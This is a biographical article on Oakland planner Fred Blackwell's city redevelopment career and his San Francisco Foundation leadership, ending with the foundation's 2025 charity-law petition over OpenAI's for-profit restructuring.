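# Fred Blackwell: from Oakland city government to the San Francisco Foundation and its challenge to OpenAI

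## Education and posts in San Francisco and Oakland, to early 2014

Fred Blackwell is a city planner from Oakland, California, who has led the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that makes grants across the Bay Area, since 2014. In January 2025 the foundation and a partner nonprofit began a campaign over the charitable assets of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Charitable assets are the money, property and rights that a nonprofit may use only for its stated charitable purpose. Before joining the foundation, Blackwell worked in neighborhood programs and city government, where much of the work was settling what residents should get from large private developments.

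The San Francisco Foundation is a community foundation, a public charity that pools gifts from many donors and makes grants mainly in one region. A private foundation usually draws on the fortune of one family or company. The San Francisco Foundation serves San Francisco and four neighboring counties, and Firestein (2021), in *A Life Spent Trying to Solve the Bay Area's Biggest Problems*, put its assets at $1.9 billion. Blackwell's largest job before 2014 was at a redevelopment agency. These local agencies in California financed building in run-down areas from the growth in property tax there, until the state abolished them all in 2012.

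### Studies and neighborhood programs, to 2005

Blackwell told Firestein that he spent his childhood in council meetings and attended an Oakland school that the Black Panther Party founded and ran. In 1987 his mother, the lawyer Angela Glover Blackwell, founded the Urban Strategies Council, a local research and advocacy group on poverty. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Identifying Our North Star*, he first noticed the foundation as a logo on one of the council's grant letters. He earned a bachelor's degree in urban studies in 1991 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college in Atlanta, and later a master's in city planning from the University of California, Berkeley.

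In 1996 Blackwell joined the San Francisco Foundation as an early-career fellow in neighborhood and community development. After some years in nonprofits, he wanted to "demystify fundraising and philanthropy", according to the foundation's *Fred Blackwell*. He then managed a multiyear initiative for the foundation in West Oakland, a poor district beside the port.

The official biography does not name that initiative, but it was probably the West Oakland part of the Neighborhood Improvement Initiative, a ten-year, $20 million program that the Hewlett Foundation began in 1996. Hewlett had three community foundations manage the work in three poor neighborhoods, and in April 2001 it paid the San Francisco Foundation $1,266,000 for a West Oakland corridor project (Hewlett Foundation, *San Francisco Foundation*, 2001). Paul Brest, then Hewlett's president, and another foundation head wrote in The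 Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Let's Stop Reinventing Potholes* (2007) that the West Oakland effort "imploded quickly". They blamed mistrust of outsiders, factions among local leaders, and quarrels with the funders over governance, but did not name Blackwell or anyone else. Some work continued, since Hewlett made another grant of $853,000 for West Oakland in 2005, but the foundation called the program as a whole "an acknowledged disappointment".

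In the spring of 2001 Blackwell began advising Making Connections, a program of the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a national funder of work on children and families. Casey was then considering 22 cities and later chose ten, including Oakland. Blackwell became the Oakland coordinator later in 2001 and added the title of director in 2003. The program worked in the Lower San Antonio, a district southeast of downtown. Wong's *Making Connections Oakland* gives the district's population as about 33,000, half of them born abroad, and its mean household income as $38,820, compared with $57,267 for the city. Casey committed $10 million to $20 million over ten years. The program was based on the idea that children do well when their families have work, savings and neighbors to rely on, so it combined job training, help with money and preparation for school.

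Under Blackwell, the Oakland site launched a loan fund for affordable housing and a campaign to help families get the tax credits they were owed, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Where Will Fred Blackwell Take The San Francisco Foundation?*. Wong's results date from at least two years after Blackwell left, so the credit for them belongs to several people. By then, about 100 of the 600 families the program hoped to reach over the decade had found jobs through it, and more than 400 had received free help with their tax returns. The program had also supported neighborhood groups that won a community benefits agreement over a large waterfront housing project. In such a contract, a developer promises benefits such as affordable homes and local jobs.

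Blackwell himself criticized the Oakland team's work in the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *A very intense and complex balancing act* (2007). Casey wanted residents to guide the work, but it also wanted measurable results soon. Blackwell thought it could have both, but not on its timetable, because informing people, translating for them and letting them argue takes longer than a funder expects. The team tried to show progress first and bring people in along the way, and as a result "we were leaving residents farther and farther behind". Given a second chance, Blackwell would have stopped to repair that before going on.

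Blackwell also complained that Casey had asked neighborhoods to become partners without telling them at the start which six outcomes it wanted. The same interview is full of praise for Casey, as one would expect in a series that Casey paid for, so his criticism is more believable than the praise.

### The San Francisco mayor's office, 2005–2007

In 2005 Blackwell became deputy director of San Francisco's Mayor's Office of Community Development under Mayor Gavin Newsom, and later its director. The office funded programs for low- and moderate-income people and neighborhoods. Its annual budget exceeded $30 million, according to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *The 2007–08 Class of Casey Foundation Children and Family Fellows* (2007).

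The main new venture of those years was Communities of Opportunity, a plan for four public housing areas in the city's southeast: Hunters Point, Hunters View, Alice Griffith and Sunnydale. The paper *Communities of Opportunity* (Howard, Newstead and Doctor, 2006) describes how the city and its consultants, the Bridgespan Group, drew up the plan. About 15,000 people lived in the area's census tracts. A quarter of the families were in crisis, and another 40 percent were fragile enough that an ordinary setback could put them in crisis. The city already spent nearly $100 million a year on children and families in the two surrounding ZIP codes, yet nearly 60 percent of the infants and toddlers eligible for subsidized child care were not enrolled. The plan therefore aimed to have fifteen public agencies, the local nonprofits and private funders follow one strategy, until most families supported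 themselves and no more than one in ten was in crisis. Blackwell argued that the city should concentrate on the worst-off places and "flood them with supports".

It fell well short. According to HOPE SF's *Lessons Learned from the Evaluation of Communities of Opportunity* (2011), the business plan called for the equivalent of 6.8 full-time staff to run the initiative, but it had two people. They had to coordinate several service systems, raise money, represent the mayor and deal with residents all at once. City departments resisted working together, and most of those interviewed on the point thought the mayor had not pushed hard enough. Many funders noticed the same thing and became less willing to give after the first two years. The evaluators did not attribute any of these problems to Blackwell, who had moved to another agency by August 2007.

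### The San Francisco Redevelopment Agency, 2007–2011

That agency had a poor reputation among Black San Franciscans. The city had founded it in 1948 to remove "blight", and in the 1960s it cleared large parts of the Western Addition, displacing large numbers of African Americans. Newsom nominated Blackwell as executive director on August 10, 2007, and the agency's commission approved him 7–0 four days later (Phelan, 2007, *Redevelopment's new face*). Blackwell has since dated the post to 2005, but press reports from the time confirm 2007. Ministers came to city hall to support him. Blackwell admitted to misgivings: "I was not leaping and jumping when my name first surfaced."

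The doubters mostly objected to the agency, not the appointee. Ahimsa Porter Sumchai, who was running for mayor, told Phelan that if the agency kept its structure, "You could appoint Jesus of Nazareth and still have problems." Ross Mirkarimi, a member of the Board of Supervisors (the city's legislature), thought a well-liked director could not make up for flaws in the agency's aims and competence. The San Francisco Bay Guardian's *Supes should run redevelopment* (2007) agreed with Mirkarimi and argued for moving control of the agency from the mayor to the supervisors. It still supported keeping redevelopment, because redevelopment raised money in a way that a city could not.

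The method is called tax increment financing. When a city adopted a redevelopment plan, it fixed the taxable value of property in the area as a base. The city, the county, the schools and other public bodies kept receiving the tax on that base. The tax on any value above it, called the increment, went to the agency. To raise money up front, the agency sold bonds, spent the proceeds on streets, sewers, parks or housing, and repaid the bondholders from the increment.

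Take an invented area with property worth $100 million when the plan begins, and California's basic property tax rate of 1 percent:

| Taxable value of the area | Total tax per year | To the city, schools and others | To the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (the base) | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| $150 million | $1.5 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| $300 million | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million |

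State law reserved at least a fifth of the increment for affordable housing. At a value of $300 million, that leaves the agency $1.6 million a year for everything else (ignoring the payments it had to pass on to other public bodies), enough to repay a loan of about $24.6 million over 30 years at 5 percent interest. If the agency borrows that sum expecting $300 million, but building stalls when the value is $150 million, the increment is only $0.5 million. The housing share leaves $0.4 million of that, a quarter of what the agency owes each year, so the scheme pays for itself only if the growth arrives. Schools and other services also forgo their share of the tax revenue from growth for decades, including growth that might have come without any plan.

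The largest use of this method in Blackwell's time was the plan for Candlestick Point and the second phase of Hunters Point Shipyard, some 700 acres of waterfront in southeast San Francisco. The site included a closed naval yard polluted enough to be on the federal list of toxic sites. Lennar, a Miami homebuilder, was to be the master developer of the roughly $8 billion project, which would include up to 10,500 homes, about 32 percent of them affordable, as well as offices, shops, parks and possibly a new football stadium for the San Francisco 49ers. Blackwell's agency led the planning, while Michael Cohen, head of the city's Office of Economic and Workforce Development, was the project's chief public advocate. Both officials spoke for it before a committee of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2010).

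In the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Tax Increment Allocation Pledge Agreement* (2010), the city and the agency irrevocably pledged the tax increment from the site to the project. The housing share was to pay for up to about 3,345 affordable homes, including a replacement for every home in the Alice Griffith public housing development. The city's plan, on file with HUD, the federal housing department, was to replace the 256 old units there one for one within a mixed development of 1,210. The rest of the increment would pay for roads, utilities and other public works. Any surplus would first repay the agency's advances to Alice Griffith, then reimburse the developer for public works it had built.

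Two clauses protected the public. Except for some of the housing money, the agency could not use tax growth from other parts of the city. If the developer reduced its taxes by having its property reassessed, it had to cover certain shortfalls.

The supervisors adopted the pledge on July 27, 2010, by 10 votes to 1. The lone opponent, Chris Daly, had backed a 2008 ballot measure to require that half the homes be subsidized. Voters rejected it, and 61 percent backed a rival measure in favor of the plan. According to the California Planning & Development Report's *Epic S.F. Redevelopment Wins Approval*, a version of Daly's housing demand narrowly failed, by 5 votes to 6, after Lennar said that more affordable homes would make the project unworkable. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, objected to the amount of parking and to a bridge over a tidal slough. Other critics thought the city's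 planning department would have listened better than the agency did, a claim Cohen called "absurd".

The agency's commissioners voted 4–0 not to renew the contract of Arc Ecology, a group that had advised on the shipyard clean-up and then criticized the plan. The San Francisco Bay Guardian's *Redevelopment throws Arc Ecology under the bus* described this as payback. The commissioners made the decision, though Blackwell headed the agency.

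The plan has produced far less than it promised. Kaslofsky (2024), director of the office that inherited the agency's contracts, listed 337 homes, about 3 percent of the planned total. All were at Alice Griffith, and all but the four managers' units were affordable. The 49ers moved to Santa Clara. A Navy contractor had done fraudulent work on the clean-up, and because of the retesting and lawsuits that followed, the Navy still held the shipyard land fourteen years after the vote. By then the developer had put about $116 million into community benefits and investment.

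Blackwell caused none of these setbacks, and most came after 2011, but they show the weak point in the financing. The new tax comes only from new buildings, and Kaslofsky described the project as infeasible without it. The original plan capped the bonds outstanding at any time at $800 million for one part of the site and $900 million for the other. OCII (2024), the successor office, proposed a single limit of $5.9 billion, citing inflation and higher costs.

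Alice Griffith also belonged to HOPE SF, the city's program for rebuilding public housing without driving out the tenants. The program's results look better. Blackwell (2020) reported in *Keeping HOPE SF's Promises* that it had retained an average of 70 percent of residents, compared with 25 percent nationally, and produced more than 750 new homes. These figures come from a supporter who had been involved from early on, but they concern displacement, the reason people had hated the agency since the 1960s.

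### Assistant city administrator in Oakland, 2011–2014

In 2011 Oakland hired Blackwell to oversee redevelopment as an assistant city administrator, one rank below the city's highest appointed official. The East Bay Express, an Oakland weekly, ranked him among the most effective redevelopment directors in California when it reported the hire. It also quoted Karen Chapple, a Berkeley professor and critic of redevelopment, who had recently said that "San Francisco's may be the only good redevelopment agency out there." In San Francisco the commission picked Tiffany Bohee, who had worked on the shipyard plan, as his interim successor.

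Blackwell, a specialist in redevelopment, started in Oakland in October 2011. The legislature had already passed the law to dissolve redevelopment agencies, and it took effect on February 1, 2012, four months into his job. Contracts that counted as enforceable obligations survived, including San Francisco's shipyard agreement, once the state's finance department had ruled on it in December 2012. But cities could no longer mark out a new redevelopment area, capture the growth in its property tax and borrow against it.

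The job was now to find substitutes for redevelopment. Oakland North, a local news site, reported that the city would take over the affordable housing programs. A later plan, the City of Oakland's *Obstacles to Community and Economic Development*, urged the city to continue the old agency's work on substandard housing, illegal dumping and vacant shopfronts, although its "fiscal tools" were gone. The loss of redevelopment also hurt the general budget. Some years later, the City of Oakland's *Mayor Libby Schaaf Selects Sabrina Landreth as Oakland City Administrator* credited Landreth with helping to steady the city's finances after the housing crash and the end of redevelopment.

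Coliseum City was Blackwell's most ambitious project in Oakland. The city's football, baseball and basketball teams all played at the Coliseum complex in East Oakland, and all three were looking at offers elsewhere. The city wanted to rebuild the area around new sports venues, with company headquarters and an entertainment district, and it invited bids in October 2011, the month Blackwell arrived. Six teams of consultants applied. According to the City of Oakland's *Council Resolution Authorizing Exclusive Negotiating Agreement* (2012), the interview panel included the assistant city administrator, presumably Blackwell. By March 2012 the council was considering an exclusive negotiating agreement, under which a city promises to bargain with only one party.

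The complex was never built. The Warriors, the basketball team, moved to San Francisco in 2019, the Raiders went to Las Vegas in 2020, and the Athletics left after the 2024 baseball season. Oakland was competing for rich franchises just after losing its best means of paying for land for them, and an assistant administrator could probably have done little about that.

Press coverage of Blackwell at the time was favorable. The Associated Press (2014) called Blackwell "instrumental in luring developers to the city" and also mentioned the effort to keep the city's sports teams. PublicCEO, a news site for local government managers, called Blackwell "a well-liked and capable technocrat". When the city administrator resigned in March 2014, Mayor Jean Quan gave Blackwell the post.

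## Oakland city administrator, then head of the San Francisco Foundation, from 2014

Blackwell's promotion came suddenly. On March 2, 2014, Deanna Santana, Oakland's city administrator for nearly three years, confirmed that she was leaving under what she called "a mutually beneficial exit strategy". According to the Associated Press (2014), she had helped close a $58 million budget deficit, and during her tenure the city evicted the Occupy Oakland protest camp and three police chiefs left. She had also unsuccessfully sought similar jobs in Dallas and Phoenix.

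Accounts of Santana's break with Mayor Jean Quan differ. East Bay Express' *Tuesday Must Reads* noted that one newspaper reported that Santana had resigned and another that Quan had asked her to leave. *Santana Quits, Blackwell Takes Reins as City Administrator* (Epstein, 2014) cited unnamed city hall sources who said Santana was angry that Quan had leaked her job search, and Quan was convinced that Santana was sabotaging the mayor's re-election campaign. Quan announced Blackwell's appointment on Monday, March 3, eight months before the election, and he started at noon the next day.

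### The administrator's powers and a short tenure

Until 1998 an appointed city manager was Oakland's chief executive. Voters then gave that role to the mayor, according to the Bay Planning Coalition's *April News from Oakland Global* (2014). Under the city charter (City of Oakland, 2020), the mayor appoints the city administrator with the council's consent, directs the administrator's work, and may dismiss the administrator at any time but must tell the council first. The administrator appoints and removes department heads, controls the city's finances, prepares the budget, and supervises purchasing and contracts. Council members may not give orders to the administrator's staff, and a member convicted of doing so loses their seat.

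A mayor needs the city administrator to carry out almost anything, and voters can fairly judge the mayor's judgment by that choice. On April 2, 29 days after starting, Blackwell announced that he was leaving to head the San Francisco Foundation. The Associated Press reported that he would stay until mid-June to help Quan choose a permanent police chief and get a budget revision through the council. Henry Gardner, who had been city manager from 1981 to 1993 and had led Quan's transition team in 2010, would replace him as interim administrator.

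Corey Cook, a political scientist at the University of San Francisco, told the Associated Press that the resignation reinforced an impression of unsteady leadership. East Bay Express' *A Rough Time for Quan* attributed that impression to a "revolving door of top officials", but said a weak debate performance the next evening might hurt the mayor more. The city also lost expertise, since a commentary that PublicCEO reposted called Blackwell its most knowledgeable person on Coliseum City, the stadium plan on which Quan's promise to keep the Raiders depended.

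Quan lost to council member Libby Schaaf that November. A state pension rule forced Gardner out in January 2015, and a second interim administrator followed. Schaaf's permanent choice, Sabrina Landreth, would be the fifth person in the job in about sixteen months, by SFBay's chronology.

Blackwell told reporters that he had been torn between "two dream jobs", according to Inside Philanthropy, and he praised Quan as he left. The most serious complaint was about his candor. East Bay Express' *Thursday Must Reads* summarized press reports that he had applied to the foundation in the fall of 2013 and had not told Quan when she promoted him. He explained that he had not expected to get the job. That is hard to reconcile with the foundation's account that it began actively pursuing him in January, before he accepted the promotion. But his application, made months before he had the city post, also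 counts against the commentary's guess that three weeks in that post had turned his dream into "more of a nightmare".

Later biographies, including the San Francisco Foundation's, call him Oakland's "interim" city administrator. The city's own papers contain both titles:

| Date in 2014 | City paper | Blackwell's title |
|---|---|---|
| March | Mayor's annual report | City Administrator |
| March 10 | Police staffing report | City Administrator |
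| May 22 | Memo on former redevelopment land | City Administrator |
| June 10 | Memo on a police oversight appointment | Interim City Administrator |

The first two papers are Quan (2014), *State of the City 2013 Report*, and Whent (2014), *Monthly Police Staffing Report*. Blackwell signed the other two, *Approval of Revised Long Range Property Management Plan* (Blackwell, 2014) and *Appointment of Citizens' Police Review Board (CPRB) Executive Director* (Blackwell, 2014). Quan thus appointed him to the full job, and "interim" appears only on the paper from his last days there. None of the four records a council vote, and KQED's *Oakland City Administrator Deanna Santana Resigns* noted in March that the appointment still needed one. If the council never confirmed him, "interim" is defensible, though it omits that Quan meant the appointment to last.

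The May memo dealt with the land that Oakland's redevelopment agency left behind when redevelopment ended. California's finance department had rejected the city's plan for it. The revised plan gave the city 67 parcels for future development and put 12 up for immediate sale. On the state's instructions, it also promised a share of the net proceeds from any later sale to other public bodies that receive property tax. Those proceeds could be very small, since the land for one project, Seminary Point, was to sell for $6,000. Another $150,000 of old bond money was to go toward the clean-up. The memo justified the deal by the roughly $406,000 a year in property and sales taxes that the finished project should bring in.

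### How the foundation works

Blackwell became the San Francisco Foundation's fifth chief executive in 66 years. According to its *Financial Statements* (2026), the foundation held $1.921 billion in assets on June 30, 2025, up from $1.737 billion a year earlier, and made $216.5 million in grants during the year. About 3,200 nonprofits received money.

More than half of the foundation's assets, $1.04 billion, are endowment, held in about 250 funds that it invests and means to keep forever. Each year it normally spends 5 percent of their average value over the previous four years, so one bad year on the markets cuts the budget only a little. In the year to June 2025 this rule yielded roughly $46.7 million for grants and administration. The board then added $10 million, bringing the total to $56.7 million, or 6.1 percent, and found another $5 million outside the endowment. The extra money was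 mainly for grantees, immigrant communities and joint giving with donors. The $10 million came from an endowment fund that the board had set up itself and could spend as it liked. That fund shrank from $10.8 million to $1.4 million, so the board cannot do the same again soon without refilling it.

The foundation's discretion over the rest is narrower. About half of the grantmaking from endowed funds uses money that donors let the foundation direct as it sees fit. The other half must follow the donor's stated purpose, unless the trustees find that the purpose has become impossible or no longer fits the community's needs.

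Another $657.4 million is in donor advised funds. A donor advised fund is an account at a charity to which a donor gives money irrevocably and from which the donor then recommends grants. The donor can take the tax deduction in the year of the gift, even if the money reaches a working charity much later. The foundation owns and invests the money, usually in pools that the donor helps choose, and legally makes the final decision on each grant. Critics complain that federal law sets a minimum payout for private foundations but not for these accounts, so money can sit idle. That objection has less force at the San Francisco Foundation, because its annual report, *Standing Strong for Our Values* (2025), put the payout rate at 26 percent. That figure covers all the funds together, so some may still have paid out little or nothing.

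Donor advised funds hold about a third of the foundation's assets but produced $158 million in grants, nearly three quarters of the total. Only 51 percent of that money went to organizations based in the Bay Area. Staff and trustees directed $49.5 million, less than a quarter of the total, to 424 organizations through the foundation's own programs. Blackwell can therefore directly set the agenda for only a small part of the giving, and he depends on persuasion for the rest. One donor, for example, put $1 million into a guaranteed income trial in East Oakland after foundation staff suggested it.

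The foundation also makes loans. In June 2025 it had 20 outstanding, worth $65.6 million, at interest rates between zero and 4 percent. Unlike grants, loans are repaid, so the foundation can use the money again. But the risk is concentrated, because one loan accounted for $26 million of the total. That loan was part of a $50 million commitment, and the foundation had to raise the rest from donors before lending it.

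### The equity agenda

When Blackwell arrived, the foundation's core programs were community development, arts and culture, community health, education, and the environment. Inside Philanthropy predicted that he would not make major changes but would involve the foundation more in the debate over the region's income gap. The second prediction proved more accurate. The foundation now makes program grants under what it calls its equity agenda, which focuses on racial and economic inclusion. The grants aim to help people in the Bay Area be economically secure, live in stable and lively communities, and have a say in public decisions. They pay for services and also support groups that organize tenants and workers to change the rules they live under.

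The clearest measured change is in the foundation's investments. In 2016 it used two funds majority-owned by women or people of color. By 2025 it used 29, and they managed 38 percent of its assets, against a worldwide average of about 2 percent. The shift does not seem to have cost the foundation money, since its ten-year returns ranked in the top fifth of endowments and foundations. However, the ranking does not separate the new managers' results from the others'.

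The evidence on grants is weaker. Among grantees that supplied the information, 81 percent had an executive director who identified as Black, Indigenous or a person of color. The annual report gives no earlier figure for comparison, and this one doesn't measure what happened to the people the organizations serve. The evidence on outcomes is mostly single cases. The Chinese Progressive Association, a grantee, helped 77 workers recover $108,000 in unpaid wages, about $1,400 each. That matters to a noodle factory worker, but it can't show whether $49.5 million a year has narrowed any gap in a region this rich.

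The agenda also changed whom the foundation listens to. Latino leaders complained that philanthropy was not accountable to them, and their conversations with Blackwell led to a standing advisory group, the Latine Kitchen Cabinet. In *Why Philanthropy Must Stay Rooted in Community*, Tafolla (2026) writes that the partnership goes back nearly a decade and helped start a program to build Latino political influence. "In order to share power, you have to share information," Blackwell said in the article, adding that the information is sometimes unflattering. He had made much the same complaint about the Casey Foundation in 2007. Tafolla was writing for the foundation's website, so the praise for the group comes from the foundation itself.

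### Housing, and advocacy before 2025

The foundation's combination of grants, loans and policy work is clearest in housing. It has made $129.5 million in housing-related grants since 2019. By the foundation's count, its loan fund has helped create or preserve 7,537 affordable homes since the fund began, fewer than San Francisco once planned for Candlestick Point and the shipyard alone. These sums are too small to end the region's housing shortage, and much of Blackwell's effort has gone into changing public policy instead.

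His most prominent role in that work was as one of three co-chairs of CASA, the Committee to House the Bay Area, alongside a developer and a housing advocate. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission, a regional planning agency, convened the committee in 2017. At the end of 2018 it produced the CASA Compact, a fifteen-year plan with ten proposals. The plan aimed to build 35,000 new homes a year, preserve 30,000 affordable ones, and protect 300,000 lower-income households, and it sought $1.5 billion a year in new money. It proposed a cap on rent increases and protection against eviction without cause for tenants, in exchange for denser zoning near transit and faster permits for builders.

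Many smaller cities objected because they had had little say in the drafting and saw the zoning proposals as an attack on local control. The state legislature enacted only part of the plan. In 2019 it capped yearly rent increases in many older buildings at 5 percent plus inflation, or 10 percent if that was lower. It also required landlords to give a reason for most evictions and created a Bay Area housing finance authority. A bill to force denser zoning near transit died in January 2020, and the new authority withdrew a $20 billion housing bond from the ballot in August 2024. Tenants thus got more of what they had bargained for than builders did, and the large new sum of public money never came. The rent law had many other backers, so the committee can claim only part of the credit.

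The Partnership for the Bay's Future, one of the foundation's collaborative programs, has the same three aims of building homes, preserving them and protecting tenants, and works mostly through local governments and community groups. The foundation also funds organizers directly. One grantee, My Eden Voice, helped win an ordinance in unincorporated Alameda County that bars landlords from evicting tenants without a legally recognized reason. The ordinance covers more than 65,000 renters.

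A community foundation can do such work because it is a public charity. Federal tax law lets public charities lobby within limits, including for ballot measures, but almost entirely bars private foundations from lobbying. Blackwell lists his three duties as setting the foundation's strategy, running the organization, and being its spokesperson. KQED's *San Francisco Foundation Celebrates 75 Years* lists efforts the foundation had made by 2023, its 75th year, including helping hotel workers win better wages and benefits and advocating mixed-income public housing in San Francisco to prevent displacement. In November 2024, two months before the foundation took up the OpenAI issue, several of its grantees led the campaign for San Francisco's Measure G, which secured $8.25 million in rent subsidies for low-income tenants.

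## Why and how the foundation challenged OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

The foundation, which had earlier campaigned on rents, wages and zoning, challenged OpenAI over charity law. The dispute was about whether a nonprofit that had built one of the world's most valuable technology businesses could give up control of it, and what the public should get in return.

### OpenAI's structure and the December 2024 plan

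Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, incorporated in Delaware and based in California. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's founding certificate "irrevocably dedicated" its property to developing AI for the public benefit. Backers promised $1 billion, but Musk gave only about $45 million over the first five years, and training costs grew much faster than donations. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) put the computing power used for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, at more than 17,000 times that used for GPT-1 in 2018.

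In March 2019 the nonprofit therefore moved most of its staff, research and computing resources into a new "capped-profit" company, which the nonprofit's board controlled. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and any return above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested about $13 billion over the next few years. Its terms were partly secret, but the petitioners, relying on press reports, said Microsoft would get 75 percent of profits until it recovered its money. It would then get 49 percent, up to a cap of about $92 billion, while the nonprofit got 2 percent.

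In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Most of the employees threatened to quit, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within days Altman was back and the directors most critical of him were leaving.

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a restructuring in which its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI wanted the new company to have ordinary shares because they would make it easier to raise money. It also faced a deadline, because investors had put in $6.6 billion that October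 on terms that would turn their money into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years.

### The attorney general's duty, and who acted first

Under California law, a charity holds everything it owns in trust for its particular purposes. The petitioners cited a 1977 case in which a court ruled that a corporation that had run a hospital could not spend its assets on medical clinics instead, however useful the clinics might be. The attorney general enforces these trusts for the public. According to the California Attorney General (2025), this duty extends to nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California, and so includes OpenAI. The office can demand documents and sworn testimony, and it can sue.

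Attorney General Rob Bonta was using these powers before the foundation became involved. On December 6, 2024, his office sent OpenAI a letter, which it described as part of an ongoing investigation, asking how the company planned to restructure, how it would transfer assets out of the nonprofit, and the value of those assets, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had also begun a review by late 2024 (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Public Citizen (2024), a consumer group, had been urging Bonta to investigate since January 9, 2024. Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, asked him to stop the conversion that December.

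Bonta was already investigating when the coalition first wrote to him. In that letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), the coalition thanked him for his "current investigation into this matter". The headline of an article by two coalition leaders, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026), therefore overstates the coalition's role. But the coalition did bring him a large group of California institutions with no competing AI business.

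### Why a local foundation took up the case

The San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit that works on the Latino wealth gap, led the coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI. Blackwell and Orson Aguilar, LatinoProsperity's chief executive, were the first two of the 27 signatories of the letter of January 29, 2025. About a dozen of the others also led grantmaking organizations. Two of these organizations, the Kapor Foundation and Omidyar Network, had already worked with Blackwell's foundation on a funding effort for fairer AI. When they announced it, Blackwell described his foundation as "in the early stages of exploring the potential of AI to advance equity", according to PR Newswire.

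The signatories were mainly worried that OpenAI's example would harm charities. A nonprofit can take tax-deductible gifts and pays no tax on its growth. If its founders can use those advantages to build a technology and then hand it to investors, other startups may do the same, and donors will have less reason to trust charities. This argument doesn't depend on any view about AI, which helps explain why funders of housing and tenant organizing made it. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025), Blackwell also mentioned the communities "most vulnerable to the systemic inequities and harms associated with AI".

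The signatories may also have stood to benefit. They later asked that OpenAI's charitable assets go to "new or existing" charities, which might include some of them or their grantees, though no signatory asked for money for itself.

### The health-care precedent

The coalition modeled its approach on the nonprofit conversions of the 1990s, when health insurers turned nonprofit businesses into for-profit ones and the state had to decide who would keep their value.

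In January 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed care business to its for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. The attorney general's office and the state regulator of health plans pressed Blue Cross to compensate the public, and it agreed to fund two new foundations, The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with stock and cash worth more than $3 billion. When Health Net, another large insurer, converted to a for-profit company, it had to set up The California Wellness Foundation with $300 million in cash and 80 percent of the new company's stock. By 1997, conversions across the country had produced more than 60 foundations with about $10 billion in initial funding.

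The heads of The California Endowment and The California Wellness Foundation signed the letter to Bonta. The San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* quotes Richard Tate of the Wellness Foundation, who credited his foundation's existence to "forward-thinking Attorneys General."

The facts of the Blue Cross case are close to OpenAI's. Both nonprofits moved their main business into a for-profit subsidiary, and in the Blue Cross case the state still insisted on payment. The state's legal position against OpenAI was weaker because it had no statute specific to AI companies. For health-care conversions, a California statute has since 1996 required public input, an independent valuation and the attorney general's written consent. A bill that would have blocked OpenAI's plan had been rewritten to address aircraft liens by the time of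 the April petition, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. The case against OpenAI therefore rested on general charitable trust law, and if OpenAI refused to cooperate, Bonta would have to persuade a court.

OpenAI's lawyers later argued that the state had relied on the health statute in the 1990s. The statute cannot explain the whole Blue Cross case, which began three years earlier. But Blue Cross also had to satisfy a health plan regulator, and OpenAI had no equivalent.

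Charitable trust law would also limit how an independent charity could spend the money. Under the hospital ruling, OpenAI's assets would have to go toward safe and widely beneficial AI, so a community foundation could not spend them on Bay Area housing.

### The January letter and the April petition

The seven-page January letter looks hurried. Its first page has the wrong year, and a footnote about Delaware law ends with the placeholder "CITE". The letter argued that a company required to weigh shareholders' interests cannot run a business whose assets belong entirely to charity. It asked Bonta to investigate both OpenAI's past conduct and its restructuring plan, and to block the plan unless the charity received an independent valuation and a governing body free of profit motives.

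The formal petition followed on April 9. It was 29 pages long and had the support of more than 50 organizations, now including labor groups such as the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council. All but four of the January signatories signed again. They accused OpenAI of the following breaches:

- **The 2019 transfer.** The nonprofit gave its staff, research and computing resources to the for-profit arm without notifying the attorney general as the law required. It kept much of the risk, while investors got most of the likely profit.
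- **Loss of control in 2023.** The board could not make its dismissal of Altman stick, so it no longer controlled the business in practice.
- **The change of purpose in 2020.** The nonprofit dropped its promise to seek to "open source" its technology (publish it for anyone to use) soon after Microsoft first invested.
- **The December 2024 plan.** The nonprofit would give up even its formal control.
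- **Violation of its tax exemption.** Private investors were benefiting from a tax-exempt charity.

The second and fourth claims were the most important, because the petitioners conceded that the 2019 structure was "technically acceptable" as long as the nonprofit's board was in charge. The open-source claim was weaker, because the original promise applied only "when applicable" and the petitioners themselves saw serious arguments against publishing powerful AI. The tax claim was probably the least useful to Bonta. That month, in response to a request from Musk, his office said that such questions were for the Internal Revenue Service.

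The petitioners wanted Bonta to examine OpenAI's accounts and then sue. They wanted a court to halt the restructuring until he had dealt with their concerns, and to make OpenAI account for all its charitable assets and value them fully, including the nonprofit's right to control the business. They also wanted all those assets transferred to charities independent of OpenAI, its managers and its investors.

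### How much the charity was worth

The coalition overstated the nonprofit's wealth in its publicity. In a January press release it referred to nonprofit assets worth up to $157 billion, and in April Blackwell referred to "over $300 billion in nonprofit assets". Both figures were valuations of OpenAI's whole business, including the parts that belonged to Microsoft, other investors and employees.

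| Figure | Date | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| At least $30 billion | October 2024 | Public Citizen's estimate of the price of control alone |
| $157 billion | October 2024 | The whole business, in a funding round |
| $97.4 billion | February 2025 | A bid by Musk and other investors for the nonprofit's assets |
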